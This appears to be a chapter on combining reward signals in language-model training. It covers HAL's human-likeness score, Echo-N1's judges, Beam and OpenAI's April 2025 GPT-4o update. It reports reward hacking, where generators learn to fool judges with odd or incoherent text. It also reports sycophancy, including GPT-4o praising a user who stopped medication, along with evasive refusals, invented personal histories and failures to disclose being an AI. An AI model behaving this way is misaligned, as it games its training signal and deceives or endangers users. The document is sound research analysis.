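The log-sigmoid avoided the collapse that raw outputs caused, but left the model slightly worse on this measure than before training. Fu and colleagues' own method is the sigmoid without the logarithm. They argue that a reward should have both an upper and a lower limit, whereas the log-sigmoid has only an upper one. The two methods also used different references, so the logarithm may not explain the whole difference in their results. The reference for the log-sigmoid was strict enough that about 85% of ordinary replies would fall below it. Most replies were therefore in the range where the log-sigmoid is nearly linear and limits the reward very little.

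Fu and colleagues' method would need changes before it could combine several criteria. Adding the sigmoids would again rank the one-sided replies A and B above the balanced C. Multiplying them would keep the preference for C and still limit the reward in both directions, but they did not test this.

In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) tried another transformation on the same helpfulness and harmlessness data. They doubled harmlessness scores below zero and compressed those above zero with a logarithm, then added the unchanged helpfulness score. A model trained on the plain sum responded to a question about culture with "I hope that helps!" and a disclaimer that it was not a doctor, while the model trained on the transformed reward answered the question.

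A language model judged the new replies more harmless in 75% of comparisons that had a winner, though 55% of all comparisons were ties. For helpfulness, the corresponding win rate was 52%. But when the researchers stopped doubling the low harmlessness scores, the helpfulness win rate fell to 7%, because the conversational model often avoided answering.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider their fixed threshold more principled than a reference that varies with the prompt. This is doubtful for reward models trained on pairs, because a raw output of zero can mean different things for different prompts. They did not compare their method directly with Wang and colleagues'.

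### When one score is unreliable

Because a product is so sensitive to a low score, a low score on any one criterion can nearly rule out a reply, even when the scoring model is wrong. Multiplication also offers almost no protection if the harmlessness model mistakenly gives a harmful reply a score of 0.98.

Products can still work well when the scores are clear-cut. In *SAIL-RL*, which trained models to reason about images and text, a product of scores beat their average by 2.3 to 3.3 percentage points on three benchmarks. Scores of 0 or 1 also worked better than graded ones, by 3.2 points on average. According to the paper, this is because language models used as judges cannot assign fine grades consistently.

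Another option is to give less weight to unreliable scores. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) raised each score to its own power and multiplied the results, which is equivalent to a weighted sum of the scores' logarithms. The best weights depend on how accurate each scoring model is and how much its errors overlap with the others'. If two models make the same mistakes, a plain product counts the same evidence twice.

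They tested this on school maths problems, using four language models to score candidate answers and fitting the weights to 200 problems. For three of the four generators, choosing the highest-scoring answer was 5 to 10 points more accurate with fitted weights than with equal weights. Fitted weights made no difference for the strongest generator. But fitting requires a trustworthy measure of success. Maths answers are easy to check, while the developer of a helpful and harmless assistant would need reliable human judgements of both qualities.

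*SCOPE-RL* (2026) limits the veto by keeping every penalty factor above zero. It multiplies the reward by 1 − λr for each kind of fault, where r is the share of reasoning steps with that fault and λ is less than 1. With λ at 0.8, a reply with one kind of fault in every step still keeps a fifth of its reward. This protects good replies from a single scoring error, but a similar floor on harmlessness would again let a dangerous reply score well if it were helpful enough.

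## HAL: human-likeness as a weighted sum of traits

HAL (Human Aligning LLMs), a method from the University of Rochester, builds a human-likeness score from separate trait ratings (Hasan, Zhao and Hoque, 2026). A language model rates a conversation on 16 traits, such as brevity and humour, and the score is a weighted sum of the ratings. This shows which traits raised the score, whereas DialogRPT's neural network outputs a single number with no such breakdown. The researchers fitted the weights to conversations with real people and AI systems, then trained conversational models to score higher.

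### From Turing tests to 16 traits

The data comes from *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025). In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages for up to five minutes with a person and an AI system, both trying to seem human, and then said which was the person. Hasan and colleagues dropped every game in which either conversation had fewer than 50 words. In the remaining 557 games, interrogators picked the person 54.6% of the time, slightly more than the 50% expected from guessing.

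The researchers built the score in four steps:

1. GPT-5 read both conversations from each game, guessed which witness was human and gave three to five general reasons. It guessed correctly 64.8% of the time.
2. The researchers grouped the 2,735 reasons by meaning, and a language model condensed the groups into 32 statements, such as "Uses lowercase texting style."
3. GPT-5 rated each conversation separately, scoring from 1 to 5 how well each statement described the witness.
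4. Logistic regression fitted a weight to each statement, so that the weighted sum predicted whether the witness was human.

The last step uses the same sigmoid as the pairwise models:

P(human) = σ(w₁ × rating₁ + w₂ × rating₂ + … + b)

With all 32 statements, the formula classified 77.5% of conversations correctly in cross-validation. The researchers then kept only the 16 statements with the largest absolute weights, and accuracy fell only slightly, to 77.1%. Both figures may be slightly too high, because the statements came from the same games as the conversations.

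The score also distinguished human from AI patients in a separate set of doctor–patient conversations about cancer, in which either a human actor or an AI played the patient. A randomly chosen human conversation would outscore a randomly chosen AI one about 91% of the time. But the AI was GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, which probably made the test easy. The score's probabilities were also badly off in this new setting. The human conversations averaged −1.66, which the formula converts to a 16% chance of being human.

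### Reading the weights

The constant b is −2.66, and the 16 weights are as follows.

| Trait of the witness | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keeps replies brief and casual | 1.37 |
| Makes typos and uses loose grammar | 0.71 |
| Texts in lowercase | 0.47 |
| Explains choices with simple personal reasons | 0.34 |
| Builds on the other person's message | 0.31 |
| Sometimes gets impatient and ends the chat quickly | 0.26 |
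| Admits not knowing something | 0.12 |
| Stays on topic and steers the conversation | −0.18 |
| Gives direct answers about self, with concrete details | −0.19 |
| Uses slang and abbreviations | −0.22 |
| Uses emojis and playful spellings | −0.25 |
| Uses casual, playful humour | −0.31 |
| Mentions the immediate context or recent activity | −0.36 |
| Asks natural follow-up questions | −0.43 |
| Makes niche cultural references | −0.50 |
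| Uses natural, idiomatic phrasing | −0.73 |

Each additional point for brevity multiplies the odds that the witness is human by about 3.9, and each additional point for natural phrasing roughly halves them. GPT-5 proposed all 16 traits as signs of a human, yet nine of the weights are negative. A witness who gets 5 on every trait scores −0.54, which corresponds to a 37% chance of being human. The highest possible score, 12.1, goes to a witness who is terse, impatient and careless about punctuation, and who never jokes or asks a question.

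Overlap between traits, such as brevity and slang, probably explains some of the negative weights, as it may for DialogRPT's Width. The AI systems' instructions are another likely cause. In about half of Jones and Bergen's games, the AI had a prompt to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang such as "fr" and "ngl", makes dry jokes and asks questions back. An AI following this prompt could easily use more slang and humour than its human competitor, which would make those traits signs of a machine. The prompt also included an instruction to keep replies very short, but brevity still has a large positive weight, perhaps because the AI systems in the other games did not have this instruction.

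Some of the traits may have come from descriptions of machines. GPT-5 chose the wrong witness in about 196 games, and its reasons in those games describe an AI that it mistook for a person. If it kept to its limit of five reasons per game, at least a third of its 2,735 reasons came from those games, because the games it got right could have produced at most 1,805.

Hasan and colleagues list the negative weights as a limitation and say that the weights are not a universal measure of human-likeness.

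### A weight that detects and a weight that trains

A negative weight on natural phrasing is acceptable for detection because, in these games, more natural phrasing was a sign of the AI when the other ratings were equal. But when the score is used as a training target, the same weight rewards a generator for phrasing things less naturally.

Suppose two simulated patients differ on only three traits. Patient A gets 3 for brevity, 4 for natural phrasing and 4 for follow-up questions, and Patient B gets 4, 2 and 1. B's total is 4.1 points higher, but only 1.4 of those points come from being briefer. The other 2.7 come from phrasing things less naturally and asking fewer follow-up questions, which would probably not make B seem more human to a doctor.

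A weighted sum also sets no limit on how much of a trait it rewards. If people tend to write shorter replies than machines, a positive weight on brevity helps to tell the two apart. But a generator can keep raising its score by shortening its replies even after they are shorter than most people's.

In one special case, a detector does make an ideal reward. Suppose that a perfect detector compares people's replies with those of the generator that a developer wants to train. Given equal numbers of each, the logarithm of its odds that a reply is human is

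log(probability that a person writes the reply / probability that the generator writes it)

With this as the reward and a KL penalty of strength β = 1, the starting probability cancels out of the formula for the ideal trained generator, which then writes each reply exactly as often as people do. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* that to achieve this, the reward must equal β times that logarithm, plus a constant that can differ between messages.

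HAL doesn't meet this condition. Its detector learned to recognise GPT-4.5, Llama 3.1, GPT-4o and ELIZA in Turing tests, whereas Hasan and colleagues trained other models to play patients. They also used DPO on pairs that record which conversation scored higher but not by how much. These pairs don't show when a generator has become as brief as a person.

### Training on the score

To build the training pairs, the researchers created 1,800 fictional patients, each with a biography, a medical condition and a reason for seeing a doctor. Eight language models wrote several conversations for each patient, and GPT-5 rated them on the 16 traits. The researchers then paired conversations for the same patient if their scores differed by at least half a standard deviation, which gave 7,175 pairs. Language models wrote both conversations in every pair, so the generators learned from the higher-scoring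 artificial patient, with no examples from real patients.

Hasan and colleagues trained seven Llama and Qwen models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models' scores rose during training, with no clear relation to size, and most were still improving when training ended.

The researchers show the change in each trait for one model, Qwen2.5-14B. Brief, casual replies, the trait with the highest weight, shifted most. The ratings also became less varied on several traits, including brevity, follow-up questions, staying on topic and giving concrete answers about oneself. The last three have negative weights, so patients who do less of each score higher. These effects are bad for patient simulation, because a trainee doctor needs patients who can describe their symptoms and who differ from one another.

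Losing variety also makes a model less human-like. Yuan and colleagues found that standard chat models' answers to the same Reddit or Stack Exchange question already varied less than people's. Using DPO to train models to prefer human answers over their own gave small or inconsistent improvements. Ordinary fine-tuning on human answers worked much better and brought both length and variety closer to human levels. Developers with enough real transcripts may therefore get better results by fine-tuning on them than by training on a score like HAL's, although this evidence comes from forum answers rather than conversations.

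### What people noticed

To test whether people noticed the difference, Hasan and colleagues asked 69 participants to play a doctor and talk to two simulated patients side by side. The participants then said which seemed more human, with partial credit for answers such as "Likely A". This produced 326 usable comparisons among three models.

| Model | Comparisons | Win rate (%) | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
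| Qwen2.5-14B after HAL training | 227 | 61.8 | 1557 |
| Qwen2.5-14B before training | 207 | 53.6 | 1519 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 218 | 34.3 | 1424 |

Many of the trained model's wins came against GPT-4o-mini, which also lost often to the untrained Qwen. The counts imply that only 108 comparisons were between the trained and untrained Qwen. The gap between their Elo ratings predicts that the trained model would win about 55% of those. The standard error could be as high as 5 percentage points, so the improvement from training is plausible but not well established.

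Afterwards, 55 participants described how they had decided. The most common criteria were natural conversation (24 people) and brevity (22). Hasan and colleagues find these answers notably similar to HAL's traits and name seven that match. Four of the seven, including natural phrasing and humour, have negative weights, so the score penalises some of the qualities participants were looking for.

The researchers also checked whether training had damaged other abilities. The table shows scores on EQ-Bench 3, a test of emotional intelligence.

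| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 22.70 | 27.00 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 33.65 | 46.75 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 40.75 | 49.00 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 54.65 | 52.25 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 58.70 | 58.45 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 58.75 | 56.65 |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 63.20 | 62.65 |

The three smallest models improved and the others scored slightly lower, though the paper's appendix lists a score of 59.95 for the 70B model after training, which would be a small gain. Results on a second emotional-intelligence test, EmoBench, changed little for most models. Hasan and colleagues say in their abstract that HAL does not affect overall performance, but these two benchmarks are too narrow to show that, since neither tests medical accuracy, mathematics or safety.

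### How far visible weights help

Hasan and colleagues argue that HAL's transparency is a practical safeguard against reward hacking, and it does have advantages. Anyone who reads the table before training can see that the score penalises natural phrasing, and a developer could set that weight to zero. After training, the ratings show which traits changed and which became less varied. ATT, the human-likeness score that Blenderbot learned to exploit, isn't broken down by trait.

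However, each rating is still a language model's judgement. GPT-5's reasons for giving a patient 2 or 4 for natural phrasing are as hidden as the workings of any other scoring model. If training produced a style that GPT-5 misread as brief and casual, the breakdown would wrongly show success. The 16 traits also leave out faults that matter in this setting, such as symptoms that don't fit the patient's stated illness.

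The ratings are also hard to interpret without a human range to compare them with. A large rise in brevity could mean that the model has become more like a person, or that it is now briefer than people usually are. Hasan and colleagues call their observations about the traits inconclusive. Rating real patients' conversations on the same traits would provide a human range, and rewarding the model for staying close to it would remove the incentive to overshoot.

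### Whether human-likeness deserves a positive weight

Hasan and colleagues want human-like models for role-play, communication training and simulated patients, where a polished assistant's style is a defect. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar need at Google, where researchers use simulated shoppers to test recommendation systems. Such simulators tend to be too wordy and unreasonably patient, so a system that does well with them may fail with real customers. Meshi and colleagues use a trained human-likeness score, but only alongside other checks, including whether simulated shoppers become frustrated with a deliberately bad recommender, as real ones do.

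Ordinary users may not want an assistant to sound human. In *HumT DumT*, Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025) measured human-like tone by comparing the probability a language model gives a text after "he said" or "she said" with the probability it gives the same text after "it said". Across five sets of human preferences, the preferred replies had a less human-like tone on average, though greetings were an exception. The differences were small, with the largest about 4%. They then used DPO, the method behind HAL, to make a model sound less human. People chose its replies 40% of the time and the original model's 36%, a difference that could be due to chance.

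This result conflicts with HAL less than it seems to, because the two studies measure human-likeness differently. "Happy to help!" counts as human-like under Cheng and colleagues' measure, but 17 of HAL's participants took excessive politeness as a sign of a machine. DialogRPT's score for distinguishing human replies from random ones mostly measures whether a reply fits the message. A positive weight on "human-likeness" can therefore reward relevance, friendliness or bad punctuation, depending on which score is used.

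Human-likeness and preference are also separate goals when people write all the replies. Yuan and colleagues trained models on human answers, giving more weight to those readers had upvoted. The models fitted readers' preferences better but became worse at predicting the full range of answers people write. The same loss occurred in all 40 runs with randomly shuffled weights, so favouring some human answers over others makes a model less representative of people, whichever answers it favours.

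The strongest objections concern deception. When GPT-4.5 used the 19-year-old persona, interrogators judged it to be the human in 73% of games, more often than they chose the real person. Jones and Bergen warn that some of the worst harms may occur when people don't know they are talking to an AI.

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a design code for chatbots, written with input from psychologists and trust-and-safety practitioners. Under the code, a chatbot must not use overly casual speech meant to make it seem human, invent personal details, or fail to disclose that it is an AI when a user seems to think it is a person. HAL rewards typos and lowercase texting, so a chatbot could raise its score by breaking the code. HAL's original 32 traits also included avoiding talk about being an AI, but that trait's weight was too small for it to make the final 16.

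Chatbots already do poorly at disclosure. Across the 26 models that Huang and colleagues tested, the violation rate for disclosure was 63%. Grok-4.7 and GPT-6 Astra had the lowest violation rates overall but still failed 53% and 59% of the disclosure checks. The researchers selected or rewrote the test messages to provoke violations, so the rates in everyday use are probably much lower.

Chen (2026), in *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning*, found that a model invented personal details, such as pets, a working-class childhood or a recent breakup, in about 40% of its turns when the conversation invited it to share something. A single instruction stopped this. A developer can therefore keep a casual tone without the false biography. Because HAL weights each trait separately, the developer could also easily stop rewarding personal reasons while still rewarding brevity.

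The evidence on emotional reliance is weaker. Chen tested whether invented histories were linked to dependence and got a Bayes factor of about 1.1, so the data hardly favoured either answer. Cheng and colleagues found that human-like tone correlates strongly (0.87) with language that implies a close relationship, but they measured text, not effects on users. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports a large experiment in which a more human-like design made people see the chatbot as more human, but the effects on engagement and trust differed between countries.

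These risks depend heavily on what the user knows and has asked for. A trainee doctor who practises with a simulated patient expects an invented life story, and Huang and colleagues' code allows informed adults to request role-play. A positive weight on human-likeness makes sense in such cases. For a general assistant, a developer could reward relevance directly and give no credit for typos or a made-up childhood.

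Honesty about being an AI works better as a gate than as a weighted trait. If a user sincerely asks, "Are you a real person?", a weighted sum could rank a charming but evasive reply above a plain, honest one. With a gate, a reply would get no credit for human-likeness unless it answered truthfully.

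## Echo-N1: training on separate human-likeness and empathy rewards

Echo-N1 is a 32-billion-parameter model that the start-up NatureSelect built for open-ended chat with people who want company or comfort. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (*Echo-N1*, 2025) fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-32B on companion and role-play conversations, then applied reinforcement learning with two learned rewards, one for sounding human and one for empathy. HAL broke human-likeness into 16 traits, but Echo-N1's judge only classifies text as human or machine. The results were reported by NatureSelect itself.

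### Reward hacking with a prompted judge

The researchers first tried to judge human-likeness with leading general-purpose language models. They prompted the models to decide whether a person or an AI had written a text, and listed signs of AI writing such as stiff phrasing, logical breaks and meaningless filler. The generator received a reward whenever the verdict was "human". During training, the reward kept rising while the replies grew stranger.

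In an example from the paper's appendix, translated into English, the text dismisses "secular morality", tells the reader that they deserve love, and ends "you, my friend, you, my hero, you, my light, you, you, you." Gemini 2.5 Pro judged it human, with a confidence of 95 out of 100. Its explanation was that the repetition showed a person overcome by emotion, and that the broken ending seemed authentic because AI writing is usually too polished. The prompt had listed exactly these faults as signs of AI. The explanation treated them as evidence of a human author instead, and a fluent enough explanation can do this with nearly any fault.

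Zhang and colleagues think leading models judge human-likeness badly because their developers train them to be helpful and harmless, which has little to do with recognising how people talk. They collected the replies that had fooled the judge and used them as a test set of "hard negatives".

### A judge that sees the conversation

The team then trained its own judge, a language model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. A reply scores 1 if the verdict is "human" and 0 otherwise.

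One version of the judge saw only the reply. It was accurate on test data, but training against it led to severe reward hacking, because the generator learned to write natural-sounding lines that ignored the logic of the conversation. If a user wrote "My dog died last night", for instance, "haha wait, are we still on for Friday?" could earn full reward. (This example is invented, since the paper prints none for this failure.)

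The other version also saw the conversation so far. The researchers describe three kinds of training data for their judges:

- single lines without context, labelled human or machine according to who wrote them
- human conversations in which a language model's reply replaces the last one
- pairs of conversations that have exchanged their last user messages but kept their original replies

The last kind is meant to teach the judge to check whether a reply follows from the message. The paper doesn't specify the labels for these shuffled examples. For the method to work, a human reply paired with the wrong message would presumably have to be labelled machine-written. If it kept its "human" label, the judge would learn to ignore the context.

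Editing may also have blurred the labels. The examples come from the data for the earlier fine-tuning, in which editors corrected typos in the human conversations and rewrote robotic phrasing in the synthetic ones. If the judge learned from the edited text, some of its "machine" examples were partly written by people. The judge may also be specific to the generators that produced those examples, as DialogRPT's detector was.

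### How good the evidence for the repair is

The table gives each judge's accuracy on ordinary test data and on the hard negatives.

| Judge | Test set (%) | Hard negatives (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 42.1 | 12.5 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 43.7 | 28.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted | 50.7 | 32.3 |
| Trained judge without context | 90.8 | 90.6 |
| Trained judge with context | 89.5 | 31.3 |

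The results clearly support training a judge instead of prompting one, but not choosing the judge with context, which got only 31.3% of the hard negatives right, about the same as Claude. The judge without context did better on both tests but still failed as a reward.

One possible explanation is that the hard negatives lack a conversation. The appendix shows only an isolated passage, which would give a judge that relies on context little to use. Alternatively, the judge may be easy to fool with emotional, repetitive text. Zhang and colleagues don't discuss the figure. They support the judge with context by saying it balanced naturalness and coherence better in training, but they give no separate measurements of this. They also don't compare judges with and without written reasoning, so it is unclear how much the reasoning contributed.

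Hard negatives also test only whether a judge can catch kinds of text that have fooled a judge before. These had fooled a prompted model, but training a generator against a new judge will favor texts that exploit the new judge's own mistakes.

A more direct repair is to show the judge a real person's reply for comparison. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, did this when training a model to imitate individual users. Their judge reads the user's earlier messages and two replies, one real and one generated, and rates from 1 to 7 which is more likely to be the real one. A 7 means that the generated reply looks more human. The reward is

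reward = (min(rating, 5) − 1) / 6

With the cap at 5, a reply gains nothing by seeming much more human than the person's own reply. The researchers had seen this kind of reward hacking in early experiments. They also penalised replies whose length differed too much from that of the person's reply.

They then asked people to pick the real reply. On chatbot conversations, participants picked the trained model's reply 57% of the time, compared with 49% for the model before reinforcement learning. On Reddit threads, the figure rose from 41% to 50%. So a language model's verdict can serve as a human-likeness reward, at least when a real reply is used as a reference. Echo-N1's yes-or-no reward is also capped in a sense, since every "human" verdict earns the same 1, but it doesn't use a real reply as a reference.

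### Empathy measured against a reference reply

Echo-N1's empathy reward uses a reference written by an AI. The developers select moments that call for empathy from conversations between human annotators. Gemini 2.5 Pro then infers what the user is like and what they need, and writes five possible replies graded from 1 to 5. The annotator who wrote the conversation checks the results. A grade of 3 means the reply has the right intention but clear flaws in wording, timing or depth.

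These grade-3 replies serve as the references. A separate empathy judge compares the generator's reply with the reference. The generator gets +1 only if its reply wins, so a reply that barely wins gets the same reward as a much better one.

To train the judge, the developers also had Gemini rewrite the weaker replies into an ideal version, then paired that version with lower-graded ones. They left replies graded 4 or 5 alone because Gemini's rewrites often made them worse.

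In an example from the appendix, the judge compares two replies to a user who says that all the memorising for a postgraduate entrance exam is breaking them down. One reply sympathises and asks whether they are still memorising. The other says "just hearing that gives me a headache", calls the task torture and offers to find some instrumental music. The judge ranks the second higher because the question in the first returns the user's attention to the task. This is reasonable, although the second reply claims to have a headache, which a chatbot can't have. The judge gave that reply 5 out of 5, a grade described in its instructions as "almost impossible to achieve".

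For this judge, the developers found that rewarding correct verdicts alone was not enough. They multiplied the reward for a correct verdict by a score between 0 and 1 for the quality of the reasoning, so good reasoning could not earn anything for a wrong verdict. With the reasoning score removed, the reward quickly levelled off and accuracy on held-out examples then fell. (The paper uses the same symbol for this reward and for the one given to the conversational model, but the experiment appears to concern the judge.)

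### The mix of prompts as a weight

Zhang and colleagues give the total reward as a plain sum:

total reward = empathy reward + human-likeness reward

Read literally, this means that every reply gets both scores with equal weight. But in the description of the training data, prompts from emotional conversations use the empathy reward, everyday chit-chat uses the human-likeness reward, and the training set combines both kinds of prompt. The two accounts are compatible if the missing reward counts as zero. However, the training section doesn't mention the split, only that combining the rewards should give a model that is both empathetic and human-like.

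The difference affects what the generator learns from an emotional conversation.

| Reply to an upset user | Both rewards | Empathy reward only |
|---|---|---|
| Empathetic and natural | 2 | 1 |
| Empathetic but robotic | 1 | 1 |
| Natural but unempathetic | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

When a reply is scored on both rewards, naturalness can make up for a lack of empathy. Using only one reward for each kind of prompt prevents this, but it also means the generator isn't directly rewarded for sounding natural when someone is upset. It can learn that only from chit-chat and carry it over, since the same model answers both kinds of prompt.

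Under the split, the proportion of each kind of prompt acts as a weight, because more chit-chat prompts mean more updates that favour sounding human. A numerical weight would have no effect if the developers used GRPO or its variant DAPO, the two algorithms they name. Both divide each reply's reward by the standard deviation of rewards in its group, so multiplying every human-likeness reward by 10 would leave the updates unchanged.

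The effective weight also changes during training. If all replies to a prompt get the same reward, the generator learns nothing from them, because none is above or below average. Suppose each batch has 70 empathy prompts and 30 chit-chat prompts, with eight replies to each. While the generator passes the human-likeness judge half the time, nearly all 30 chit-chat groups contain both passes and failures. Once it passes 95% of the time, only about 10 do. The other 20 or so no longer train the generator to sound human, even though the mix of prompts is still 70 to 30.

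The developers alter the balance further by discarding empathy prompts on which the generator already reliably beats the reference. They don't report the final proportions or test other mixes. Anyone trying to reproduce Echo-N1 would therefore have to guess the mix, which determines how much human-likeness counts.

### Scalar and generative reward models

The empathy judge is a *generative reward model*, which writes an analysis and then a verdict. Most reward models in the earlier cases were *scalar*, meaning they output a single number. For comparison, the developers fine-tuned a scalar model, WorldPM-72B, on the same empathy data. The table shows how often each model picked the better of two replies, first on data like the training data and then on replies from a different generator, Kimi-K2.

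| Model | Familiar data (%) | Replies from Kimi-K2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| WorldPM, scalar | 98.0 | 78.3 |
| Echo-N1's 32B empathy judge | 93.3 | 69.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 88.8 | 92.0 |

WorldPM scored higher than the empathy judge on both sets, but the test was harder for the generative models, which had to pick the right reply whichever came first. Gemini did best on unfamiliar replies, but it needed a prompt of thousands of tokens, which made it too slow and expensive for training.

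Training with WorldPM as the reward failed within a few steps. Replies grew to the maximum length, whatever their content, because WorldPM had learned to score longer replies higher. The better replies in the training data were usually longer. With the empathy judge, the reward rose steadily.

This comparison doesn't show that writing an analysis makes a reward model more robust, because the empathy judge also differs from WorldPM in size and in how it produces the reward. Its reward depends on a reference and is either 0 or 1. The developers found that both features also delayed hacking of WorldPM. Hacking began after about 3,000 samples without a reference and about 4,000 with one, and it also began later when they rewarded wins and losses instead of probabilities.

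The reference probably helps because it is used to turn WorldPM's scores into a probability of winning, which limits how much reward replies can gain by getting longer. Subtracting a reference alone made no difference in the earlier helpfulness test.

A steady rise in reward is weak evidence in any case, since the reward had also kept rising with the prompted human-likeness judge. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026), a 3-billion-parameter model learned to predict the next line of everyday conversations. The reward came from a language model that scored how closely each reply matched the real one in meaning and information. The score climbed throughout training, to about 1.4 out of 2, or 1.8 when the model reasoned before replying. Yet people never preferred either trained model's replies to the real ones, whereas they had preferred the untrained model's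 replies 36.5% of the time. The trained models' replies had become wordy and full of needless affirmations.

Gandhi and colleagues used the same small model as the judge and as the starting point for the generator, so a stronger judge might have performed better. Training directly on the real replies, without a judge, raised the win rate to 47.25%.

### What Echo-N1 gained

The table shows the model's scores on three automatic tests over the course of training. The conversational reasoning test, which the company built itself, covers skills such as remembering what the user said.

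| Test | Qwen3-32B | After fine-tuning | Echo-N1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness (CharacterEval) | 2.85 | 3.08 | 3.12 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 79.02 | 81.29 | 82.61 |
| Conversational reasoning | 45.45 | 29.09 | 34.55 |

Most of the gain in human-likeness came from fine-tuning on example conversations. Reinforcement learning, which included the human-likeness reward, added only 0.04. Fine-tuning also considerably weakened conversational reasoning, and reinforcement learning recovered only a third of the loss.

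The empathy results look much stronger. On the company's static test, an AI judge preferred Echo-N1 to the original Qwen3-32B in 79.9% of comparisons and to the fine-tuned version in 65.9%. But the judge also preferred the original to the fine-tuned version in 64.8%, which is hard to reconcile with the other two figures. Given the 65.9% and 64.8% results, the Bradley–Terry formula, which assumes that models differ on a single scale of quality, predicts that Echo-N1 would beat the original only about 51% of the time.

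The company also ran 30 longer conversations with simulated users. Echo-N1 met the success criteria in 14, the original Qwen3-32B in none, and Doubao 1.5 Character, a larger commercial model, in 4. Scoring tracked progress in three areas: emotional support, helping users see things differently, and encouraging them to act. Echo-N1 made progress mainly by offering new perspectives. It tended to regress on emotional support, which is surprising for a model trained on empathy.

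This evaluation also uses hand-set weights. Its main index gives 40% to outcomes, 40% to stability and 20% to efficiency. The final score weights that index at 0.6 and an AI panel's ratings at 0.4, although the text describes this split as "balanced" and gives it as 50/50. The weights in the final score don't affect the ranking, because the six tested models rank in the same order on the index and in the panel's ratings.

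A bigger concern is that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the reference replies, helped create the judge's training data, scored the static and simulated conversations, and was part of the panel. It also came first in the final ranking. Echo-N1 may have partly learned to match Gemini's preferences, and the paper reports no human ratings of Echo-N1's replies that could test this.

### Beam and repeated human ratings

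Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar kind of training with far more checking against people. Beam is a general-purpose model. Its developers required it to keep its identity as an AI assistant under all circumstances and did not reward it for passing as human.

For open-ended conversation, Beam's reward came mainly from a generative reward model that compared each reply with a fixed reference reply and rated it on five levels, from strongly disfavoured to strongly favoured. The developers found that this worked better than scoring each reply alone, which produced scores too close together, or using the model's probabilities, which gave nearly the full reward for trivial differences.

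Every two weeks the developers collected new human judgements of the latest Beam version's replies to 200 to 300 prompts. Five annotators compared each pair of replies and rated them on nine attributes, including correctness, coverage, focus and tone. The developers used these judgements to recalibrate the reward model and a separate judge for their internal rankings.

Over the repeated ratings, the weights people implicitly gave to the attributes changed as Beam improved. Coverage most influenced which reply people preferred at first, but focus later became more important. This could have happened without any change in people's values, because coverage stops affecting the choice once most replies have it. Weights fitted to an early version of a generator can therefore be wrong for a later one.

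Beam still had problems with reward hacking. In the first version of training, quality peaked early and then collapsed as the generator exploited the reward model. Training on tasks that required follow-up questions also made Beam ask unnecessary ones elsewhere. Reflection AI added two graders, one for unnecessary content and one for withheld content, and multiplied the preference reward by their penalty factors. It based each penalty's weight on how often human labels confirmed the fault the grader flagged. The weight therefore measures how reliable the grader is, which is easier to check than a judgement of how bad a follow-up question is.

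After training, the internal judge predicted that people would prefer Beam to a rival model, GLM-5.2, 56.5% of the time, and human raters preferred it 56.3% of the time. Reflection AI ran this single comparison itself, but it tests the judge against people's choices, which a rising reward curve cannot do.

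## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a new reward signal shifts the balance

Reflection AI checked Beam's reward against people's choices, but such a check works only if people choose good replies. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, to a version that trial users had liked. It withdrew the update within days because the model was *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them when it should have disagreed. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), a new reward based on users' approval probably contributed.

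### What users met

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that day it changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

Besides flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists replies that users reported. When one user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

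### How a new signal can reverse the order

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. The April update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. Among other changes, it also altered how the model used memories of earlier conversations and brought in fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

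An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply 0.2 higher than a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 0.5 higher. If the primary signal has a weight of 1 and the thumbs signal a weight of w, the flattering reply's combined score is higher by 0.5w − 0.2. Raising w above 0.4 therefore makes the flattering reply win, even if neither reward model changes.

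Raising the weight on the thumbs signal makes the trained generator flatter more often, even when the weight is still too low to change which reply ranks first. The table uses the earlier formula for the ideal trained generator, with a KL penalty of β = 0.1 and a starting generator that writes the two replies equally often.

| Weight on the thumbs signal | Candid reply's lead in total reward | Flattering share after training |
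|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 12% |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 27% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.6 | −0.10 | 73% |

Raising the weight from 0 to 0.2 more than doubles the flattery, although the candid reply still has the higher reward. A developer who checked only which reply had the higher reward would not notice the increase.

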